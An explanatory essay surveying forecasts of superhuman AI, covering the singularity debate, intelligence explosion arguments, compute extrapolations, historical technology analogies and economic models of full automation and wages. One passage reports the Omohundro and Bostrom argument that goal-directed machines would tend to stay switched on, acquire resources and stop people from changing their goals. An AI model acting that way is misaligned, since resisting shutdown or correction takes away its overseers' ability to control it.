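In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and their comments appear with Vinge's replies in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson himself objected to the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that a creature that can think abstractly should be able to understand a higher intelligence at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

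Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, for example that a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He settled on the claim that progress in a world with superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much weaker than saying that all models must be discarded, and it leaves open the possibility that forecasts would only be worse than usual.

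The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in the same discussion that if people could know nothing about the outcome, they would have no reason to try to influence it. Vinge had urged people in his essay to set initial conditions that make a bad outcome less likely. Following that advice requires some knowledge of which conditions lead to which outcomes.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument by email for two weeks. Hal Finney, a programmer, considered the idea that people will be to superhuman machines as insects are to people. Insects know nothing of mortgages or music, but butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches thrive in kitchens. Their simple model of the world works for the few things it covers. People might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that human concepts can describe. The analogy is less comforting than Finney made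 it sound, because he considered only insects that coped and left out animals like the dodo, whose model of large animals did not prepare it for sailors.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by Bostrom, argue that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to win at chess would both be more likely to succeed if they stayed switched on, gained resources, improved their own abilities and kept anyone from changing their goals. An observer who doesn't know the final goal could therefore still expect these behaviours, much as a novice can expect a strong chess player to protect the king without knowing the player's plan.

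The argument applies to machines that pursue lasting goals fairly consistently. A system that answers one question and stops has little use for more resources. The argument also lets us predict which subgoals machines will tend to pursue, but not how far they will pursue them, and Bostrom warns that a clever agent may pursue a familiar subgoal by means that nobody thought of. If many such machines compete for the same resources, we can't tell from the argument which will get them or what will happen to people in the meantime.

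Physics provides firmer predictions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists limits that apply to any intelligence. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so any machine on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars would face a delay of at least three minutes each way. Erasing information requires energy. Measurements have finite precision, and some mathematical questions cannot be answered by any procedure. Experiments on living things mostly run in real time, so a study of how patients fare five years after treatment takes at least five years unless a simulation can replace it.

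These limits mean that a superintelligence couldn't do just anything, but they don't help much with the cases people care about. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to derive from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The limits from computational complexity are also often less restrictive than they look, because they describe the hardest cases, and a good approximation may be enough in practice.

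### Does intelligence keep feeding on itself?

The emails of 1998 also contain an early quarrel about step 4 of Good's argument. Yudkowsky had imagined computers as capable as human engineers that take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

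On paper, speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not plausible and that he had meant it to illustrate feedback. In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that if more thinking about hardware makes hardware improve faster, the growing number of hardware engineers should already have shortened the doubling time. He didn't think it had, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

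In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding against the growth premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, so each round of improvement takes more effort than the last. He adds that one slow part of the process can delay the rest, that hardware will run into physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Since the premise requires fast growth to continue for a long time, he thinks its defenders need much stronger evidence than they have given.

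Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, but they draw a different lesson from Bloom's figure. Training more human researchers takes years and costs a great deal. If AI could do the researchers' work, a company could run 18 times as many of them as soon as it had the computing power. On their estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, that would take

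$$\log_{10} 18 \approx 1.26 \text{ years}$$

at roughly the same cost, or about fifteen months.

This is a good answer to the claim that harder research must stop the feedback, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The tenfold figure already includes yearly improvements in hardware and algorithms. Those improvements come from research, so the calculation assumes that research will keep producing them, which is what Thorstad doubts. Eighteen copies of one model may also have much the same ideas. As Genewein and colleagues concede, artificial researchers must still run experiments and wait for the results. If AI did nine tenths of a project a hundred times faster and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole project would go only about nine times faster.

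Thorstad's point about modest gains depends partly on the units used to measure them. Chess programs gain a roughly steady number of rating points each time their computing power doubles, which looks modest. The same progress looks explosive when measured by the odds of winning, because a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead to odds of a hundred to one. Nobody has shown which kind of scale suits general intelligence.

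Both sides expect growth to level off eventually but disagree about where. Growth that stopped at a hundred times today's research capacity would be finite but would still leave human intelligence far behind, as Good said. The answer also depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which companies have begun to measure.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* tries to describe the period that Vinge thought human models could not. It uses AGI for a system at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its test for ASI is a comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. An ASI should reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The technology is limited to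 that of 2010 because the experts could otherwise, in principle, build an ASI and have it solve the problem. A machine that could do every human task as well as a good specialist, but no better, would fall between the two definitions.

There is also a theoretical ceiling. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

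Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simpler environments count for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, and it is best only on average, so another agent can outscore it in a particular environment. The theory therefore establishes that a maximum score exists but doesn't predict how close any system will be to it by 2036.

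For that, Genewein and colleagues extrapolate. They estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gives the growth of effective compute:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10. After ten years, effective compute would be $10^{10}$ (ten billion) times larger. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, more copies could run then than there are people.

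Their second calculation leaves out the growth in spending. Hardware and algorithms alone make a fixed piece of work $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ times cheaper each year, which they round down to 4. Since $4^{10}$ is about 1.05 million, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Slower rates give very different prices for the same workload:

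| Cost divided each year by | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $977,000 | $954 |
| 3 | $4.1 million | $17,000 |
| 2 | $31 million | $977,000 |

The ten-billion figure is the less reliable of the two results because it depends on rapid growth in hardware spending. If that spending grew 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year would spend about $9.5 trillion a decade from now, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. Slower growth in spending might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers find better ones partly by running large experiments. The cost calculation doesn't depend on growth in spending, and prices for a given level of performance have lately fallen faster than it assumes, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year according to estimates the paper cites. Some of that drop came from price competition, which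 cannot continue indefinitely.

Both calculations also concern computing, not ability, and the price falls only for work that AI can already do. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute adds one step a year. Ability would instead grow tenfold a year if it rose in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can settle which is true, but they think the falling price of today's abilities could by itself bring "Cognitive Industrialization", in which routine mental work becomes a cheap commodity, even if the best models stopped improving.

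### Four pathways and seven frictions

They describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once. The most straightforward is to scale up computing, models and data. This is the only way with past trends to extrapolate. Millions of human-level systems running at high speed might together amount to an ASI, even if no single system did. Researchers might also discover a new kind of architecture or training method, which is nearly impossible to forecast because anyone who could describe it in detail would already have discovered it.

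ASI could also emerge from groups of AI systems that work together like a company. An artificial chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from having members with different skills, and it is unclear how far a group of copies of one model could benefit in the same way.

The last pathway is Good's, in which AI improves AI. A system can write better code for its successors or produce better data for them to learn from. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself while its design stayed the same. Groups of systems can also divide up work, which saves resources, and use what they save to specialise further. The paper finds no historical precedent from which to predict whether such feedback loops would accelerate or fizzle out.

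It lists seven frictions, each with something that might offset it:

| Friction | Possible offset |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Earnings from AI and greater efficiency |
| Large neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Artificial researchers |
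| AI cannot form new concepts | Larger groups of AI systems, or learning from direct experience |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work quickly enough | AI that helps with evaluation |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Competition between companies and countries |

The friction about new concepts comes with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but only on what people knew before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI could master everything people have already understood and then slow to the pace at which experiments yield new ideas. OpenAI's recent mathematical results don't settle this, since a proof can be new without requiring new basic concepts. The friction about governments is also hard to forecast, because it depends on decisions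 that people have not yet made and that a convincing forecast might change.

Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that the arrival of human-level AI may not be a single great step. If progress continues to accelerate, which they say nobody can rule out, society might instead go through a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. Vinge's wall stands at one point in time, whereas a series would let forecasters see the effects of one change before predicting the next. The paper accordingly recommends using several different models, tracking indicators such as the efficiency of algorithms, and revising forecasts often. That works only if the changes come slowly enough to measure. If costs fall fourfold a year, an economist who waits three years for good data will be studying the effects of a price 64 times higher than the current one.

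## Comparisons with farming, industry and electricity

Some researchers compare AI with past technological changes. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity or the digital computer, and that such technologies change economies, armies and politics widely but slowly. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, he thinks the closest comparisons are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. A government could plan to adapt over decades if it expected AI to resemble electricity, but it would have to prepare for a different kind of society if it expected a new Industrial Revolution.

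### Electricity in the factory

A general-purpose technology has uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example of a successful invention that doesn't qualify. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its higher level and grew no faster than before. The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, had longer-lasting effects because firms kept finding new products and new ways of working that used electric power.

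The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made American factories the standard example of how slowly a new technology can affect productivity. Companies began selling electric power in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s, when electricity began to affect productivity growth, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please! recounts.

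A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who went electric usually began by replacing the engine with a large motor and keeping the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The big improvement came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But that often meant building a new factory while the old one still worked.

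Suppose a new electric factory would cost an owner $c_e$ a year to run and $k_e$ a year to pay for. Her steam factory costs $c_s$ a year to run, and she has already paid for it. Replacing it makes sense only if

$$c_e + k_e < c_s$$

An owner who is starting from nothing has to pay for a factory either way. If a new steam factory would cost $k_s$ a year to pay for, she should choose electricity whenever

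$$c_e + k_e < c_s + k_s$$

Electricity could be the better choice for every new firm and still spread only as fast as the old factories wore out.

Only some of this delay would carry over to AI. A law firm has no equivalent of a factory's engine house to scrap, so $k_e$ is small for a lot of office work, though not for a port or a hospital that needs robots. People also needed time to work out how to lay out an electric factory, but machines that could do every human task could work out such changes themselves. Electricity is therefore a better guide to AI that does some tasks than to AI that does all of them.

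David was interested in computers, which had raised measured productivity surprisingly little by the end of the 1980s. Sceptics objected that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and he later defended the parallel with more evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, expect it to diffuse slowly for similar reasons. So does the economist Robin Hanson in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias. However, he also made the most dramatic forecast based on farming and industry.

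### Three levels of "transformative AI"

People who discuss AI's effects often call it "transformative", which can refer to either of Garfinkel's comparisons. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two years later, Allan Dafoe asked only for "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Meanwhile, consulting firms were reporting that AI was already transforming finance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three levels to keep these claims apart:

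| Level | What changes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One important area of life, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most areas of life and the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The nature of civilisation | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level the change has to be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. For example, a country that tried to give up electricity today would probably lose many lives as hospitals and trade broke down.

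People still disagree about which earlier technologies AI most resembles. *Engines of Power*, an article on military innovation, argues that AI is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, the narrow advances to which much work in its field compares it. Perez (2024) sees AI as one part of a larger technological revolution. She compares AI with synthetic materials such as nylon, which spread into every industry without being a technological revolution in their own right.

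The levels clarify what someone is claiming, but they are hard to apply in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list steam power as a general-purpose technology and also count it as part of the Industrial Revolution. Someone who watched a steam engine pump water out of a mine in 1750 could not have known which level steam power would reach, because that depended on how people used it over the next century.

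### Extrapolating from the growth of the world economy

The comparison with farming and industry can also be made using growth rates. According to the short essay *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0. The next doublings took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and the last ended in 1975. If growth has sped up this much before, it might do so again.

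Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats economic history as a few long periods, or growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He fitted this model to estimates of world output that go back two million years, and put the growth of animal brains before them as an earlier mode:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the mode before |
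|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

World output has never actually doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model industry takes over gradually, so growth was still a mixture of the old rate and the new one when he wrote, and output was doubling about every 15 years. To estimate the next mode, he assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the three in the table. The largest and smallest speed-ups give these doubling times:

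$$\frac{6.3 \times 52}{250} \approx 1.3 \text{ weeks} \qquad \frac{6.3 \times 52}{140} \approx 2.3 \text{ weeks}$$

Hanson concluded that if the pattern holds, the world economy will probably move to such a mode within a century. He admitted that this sounds fantastic, but added that a correct forecast made before either earlier transition would have sounded just as fantastic.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model, in which output is the sum of four parts that each grow at a constant rate. It fits the past almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. Yet the same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model, which the data do little to settle. Hanson prefers the model that predicts a doubling time of weeks, but the simpler one did better in a test he ran. Using only figures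 up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold.

David Roodman, in a 2020 analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to describe everything since 10,000 BC with a single rule. If $y$ is world output, its growth rate is

$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If $B$ is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date $t^*$. Each doubling then takes a fixed share of the time that remains:

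$$\text{doubling time} = (1 - 2^{-B})\,(t^* - t)$$

Roodman estimated $B$ at about 0.55, which makes the share about 32 percent. He also added random shocks to the model to represent events like the Black Death. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

Output can't be infinite, and Roodman does not expect it to be. He takes the result as a sign that the model stops working at some point and that the human economy is unstable and might grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, simulated output shot up and then crashed.

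Predicted dates for runaway growth have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, quoted in *The Social Atom* (2007), put the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

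Roodman's curve was also running ahead of the economy when he published it. On the curve, a doubling of output that ended in 2019 should have started in 2006, but it started in 2000. In his own tests, the model instead underestimated output around the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave output as high as that of 1820 about a 5 percent chance. It also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, even with the earlier data included. This is evidence for Hanson's view that industry was a break with the past rather than a bump on one long curve.

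### How good are the figures?

Garfinkel is himself a critic of such extrapolations. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that growth sped up in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer made this claim in an influential 1993 paper. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most of the other figures for early periods were also extremely unreliable, and the better ones fitted the claim slightly less well. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and it may have happened only once.

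Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended gradual acceleration in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Suppose that population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before that:

$$5^{10000/1700} \approx 13{,}000$$

Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But Christiano conceded that the estimate for the year 0 could easily be badly wrong. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives

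$$2^{10000/1500} \approx 100$$

A hundredfold increase is quite plausible, and it would leave little sign that growth had sped up before the industrial era. The evidence for that earlier acceleration therefore depends on one doubtful number for the Roman period. Christiano still preferred gradual acceleration, partly because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate jumps. Asked whether growth will take off soon, he summed up the historical record as "maybe, maybe not".

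Roodman answered that growth need not rise in full proportion to output for the curve to explode, since any $B$ above zero is enough. He added that replacing the curve with separate jumps does not rule out another jump, as Hanson's forecast shows. Both points are fair, but they support the possibility of a takeoff and give little support to the date of 2047. Roodman himself wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than a loose verbal argument.

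Garfinkel's criticism doesn't contradict his chapter, which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution because AI might replace human labour. That reason doesn't depend on population estimates for the years before 1700.

### What two transitions can teach

Even perfect figures would leave only two transitions to learn from, since one of the three speed-ups in Hanson's table compares the human economy with the size of animal brains. To test his method on the second transition, from farming to industry, suppose that someone in 1700 had known his figures for brains, hunting and farming. If she had expected the next speed-up to resemble one of the earlier two, she would have predicted a doubling time of about four to six years. This would have been a respectable guess, since the fastest doubling so far took about 15 years. But if she had also expected farming to last for as many doublings as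 hunting did, she would have put the next transition at around the year 3200, about 1,200 years later than the date in Hanson's table.

People also remained the workers in both transitions, moving from gathering food to growing it and later from fields to factories. Hand-loom weavers suffered badly when power looms arrived (Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*), but unemployment did not keep rising for the next two centuries. New machines raised demand for work that only people could do. If machines could do that work too, the long record of displaced workers finding other jobs would no longer be good evidence that they will keep doing so.

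People who lived through the earlier changes also lacked the concepts historians now use to describe them. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe introduced the term "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s, when governments also began to compile modern national accounts. A weaver in 1810 could see his wages falling, but he had no statistics for economic growth and could not have known that later generations would treat growth as normal. The first farmers probably noticed even less, because the change to farming took many generations.

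Today's forecasters may be in a similar position. Roodman suggests that economic statistics a century from now might include the welfare of artificial minds, which could greatly outnumber people. A forecast of world output for 2126 would then be about a quantity nobody has defined yet.

### Disputes about AGI as disputes about history

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society differ mostly over how technology develops over long periods, and much less over the technology itself. They divide these people into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely.

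The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their main example of the strong position. He accepts that each technology improves quickly for a time and then levels off, but he claims that a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe. A sceptic can agree that each technology levels off and still deny that another must follow. No test of a current AI system would settle the disagreement, because it is about what the past allows them to expect.

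Fisher and Severini conclude that knowing how AI works does not by itself qualify someone to predict its long-term effects, and that historians and others should have a larger part in the debate. The 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues partly supports them, since the experts it surveyed disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects. But Fisher and Severini's argument applies to only some of the disputes. One of the three questions they examine is whether intelligence can exist outside living things, which is more a question for philosophy and computer science than for history. Test results have also changed what people can reasonably doubt, most obviously about AI's ability in mathematics.

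History is still useful for correcting some confident claims. World output took centuries to double before 1700 and now takes about twenty years, so growth of two or three percent a year is not fixed. Electrification shows that a technology can work well long before it changes the economy. Neither precedent shows when AI would change the economy or who would gain from it.

Comparisons are more useful when they identify a cause that researchers can look for in the new case. Electricity's benefits were delayed because factories had to be rebuilt, and researchers can find out how many firms would have to rebuild before they could use AI. The usual reason to expect faster growth from a new Industrial Revolution is that firms could build machines far more quickly than people can raise and train workers. No earlier transition tested that reasoning, because the economy still needed people each time.

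## Economic models in which machines can do all work

Economists can study an economy that no longer needs workers with simplified models. They specify which tasks production requires, whether people or machines can do each task, and how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The results depend heavily on whether machines can do all the tasks or only nearly all.

### Why 99 percent is different from 100 percent

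Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for at least 200 years. In their model, output $Y$ depends on a continuous range of tasks, where $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people or machines complete:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$A$ is the general level of technology. The number $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Aghion and his co-authors concentrate on values of $\sigma$ below one, where every task is hard to replace. For example, a hospital that doubles its surgeons but hires no more nurses can't treat twice as many patients. Any task that machines can't do is then a bottleneck that limits the gain from automating the rest.

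An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy. In that case $\rho = -1$, and

$$Y = \frac{A}{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{X_i}\,di}$$

Suppose that $A$ is 1 and that people do every task, with one unit of labour on each, so output is also 1. Machines then take over a share $s$ of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. For those tasks $1/X_i$ falls to zero. If the workers in the remaining tasks carry on as before and the others stop working, output becomes

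$$Y = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the displaced workers instead move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets $1/(1-s)$ times as much labour, and output becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if labour stays put | Output if labour moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no finite answer | no finite answer |

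*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives an example that fits the first row. In an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, making writing 100 times faster might only double output, because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings.

Workers do extremely well when machines can do 99 percent of tasks. The machines are free, so all the income goes to people, and each worker earns 10,000 times as much as before by doing the remaining 1 percent. Automating that last 1 percent changes the size of the economy, but it also removes the reason for the high wage, because production no longer requires workers.

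This contrast depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another. If the elasticity is one or more, free, unlimited machines at a single task are enough to make output infinite. Aghion and his co-authors also show that with an elasticity of exactly one, growth can explode when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, if new ideas raise output strongly enough.

### What infinite output means

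The formulas give no finite answer at 100 percent because the example made machines free and unlimited, which leaves nothing to hold output back. Real machines require chips, energy and land. If the economy has a finite stock of machines $K$ and they do everything, the model reduces to

$$Y = AK$$

Output is then finite on any given date, and growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines. Suppose that machines worth \$100 produce \$40 of output a year, that their owners invest 20 percent of it, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out. The owners add \$8 of machines and lose \$5, so the economy grows by 3 percent. If the machines were twice as productive, it would grow by 11 percent, and if they were four times as productive, by 27 percent. In general, if $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology, $v$ the share of output invested and $\delta$ the share of machines that wears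 out,

$$g_Y = g_A + vA - \delta$$

Full automation would therefore not bring explosive growth immediately if the machines were no more productive than today's. But the growth rate keeps rising as long as $A$ does. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every moment.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date. This happens in the model when machines also take over all research. New ideas raise output, owners use the output to build machines, and the machines find more ideas. In a simplified version, the growth rate of technology is $A^{\phi}$, with $\phi$ above zero, the kind of rule Roodman fitted to world output. Here too, the infinite result means only that growth would continue until something outside the model stopped it. We can't infer from it that goods would be unlimited, or who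 would own them.

One essential human task in research can prevent such an explosion, for the same reason that slow experiments would hold back artificial researchers. Aghion and colleagues find that, under these conditions, a single increase in research automation gives a one-time gain but doesn't change long-run growth.

They also describe an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so it keeps approaching full automation but never reaches it. Growth settles at an ordinary rate, and workers continue to receive about two thirds of all income, even though the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. People living in that economy could not tell from a century of steady growth and steady wages how close machines were to doing every task.

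### Restrepo's economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens after machines can do the last task. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. If $L(\omega)$ is the labour and $Q(\omega)$ the computing power that go into work of type $\omega$, the amount completed is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

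$\alpha(\omega)$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that $\alpha(\omega)$ eventually becomes finite for all work, and that total computing power $Q$ grows without limit. For physical work, he treats $Q$ as a bundle of computing and energy that can control machines. A finite $\alpha(\omega)$ can still be large, so it may still make sense to leave some work to people.

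Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot grow forever unless the supply of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national defence. The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays the same. He suggests that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics, though he says the boundary will depend on what people in the future want.

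Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. If some of it depended only on people, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the value of automating it would keep rising until it exceeded the cost. When all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\right)$$

$H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $C_s$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them at the hardest task they can do. $A$ is now the output from one unit of computing power. The contributions of people and computers are added together, so output would keep growing with $Q$ even if everyone stopped working. Supplementary work that people still do adds another term, which cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

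A worker's wage is what her employer saves by not using computers instead:

$$W_s = A\,C_s$$

People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate the work. Their jobs may be secure, but their wages won't grow with the economy. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, can be no larger than

$$\frac{\sum_s C_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s C_s H_s}$$

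Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about $10^{21}$. At the lower estimate, eight billion people together perform $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations a second. If computers matched that total, workers could receive at most half of all income. If computers performed $10^{27}$, workers' share would be at most 7 percent, and at $10^{28}$ it would be less than 1 percent, though wages would be the same in all three cases.

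The world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. Growing from $10^{21}$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ would take about 44 years at that pace, or about five at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Counting operations is a crude way to compare people with computers, but the labour share tends to zero for any finite value of $C_s$.

### Why wages need not fall, and when they might

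Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI, because a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would do this if their wages outside fell below what they could make in the zone, so total wages would not fall below their old output.

The floor applies to workers as a group, so a translator could still lose most of her income while a nurse gained. It also holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would need land, water and energy, and data centres might outbid them for all three. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rent would still rise. That would help landowners, but a tenant could end up with a lower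 wage and a higher rent.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing each requires. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises over time. If there is a limit to how much computing a human task can require, perhaps because the brain is finite, machines can eventually do them all. Otherwise, people always have some tasks left.

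*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four scenarios. In the most conventional, output grows by about 2 percent a year. In two others, machines take over all work, within about 20 years in one and about five in the other. In both, wages rise faster than usual at first and then collapse. In the fourth, wages fall behind but eventually start growing again, because automation remains incomplete.

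A small example based on the model of Aghion and colleagues shows how wages can rise and then fall. Suppose an economy has four machines for every worker, that each machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do, and that the elasticity is again 0.5. Output per worker and wages then depend on how many tasks the machines can do:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
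|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, machines make workers more valuable by doing the other tasks. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain and wages fall. Once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, a worker earns exactly what a machine earns. She is no worse off than before automation, as Restrepo's argument implies, but her wage is about 60 percent below its peak.

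The effect of adding machines then depends on whether automation is complete. With 99 machines per worker and full automation, output per worker is 100, the wage is still 1, and the labour share is 1 percent. If machines could never do the last fifth of the tasks, adding more of them would raise the wage towards 25. Rising wages would be consistent with either outcome for most of the transition, so they are poor evidence of which one is coming.

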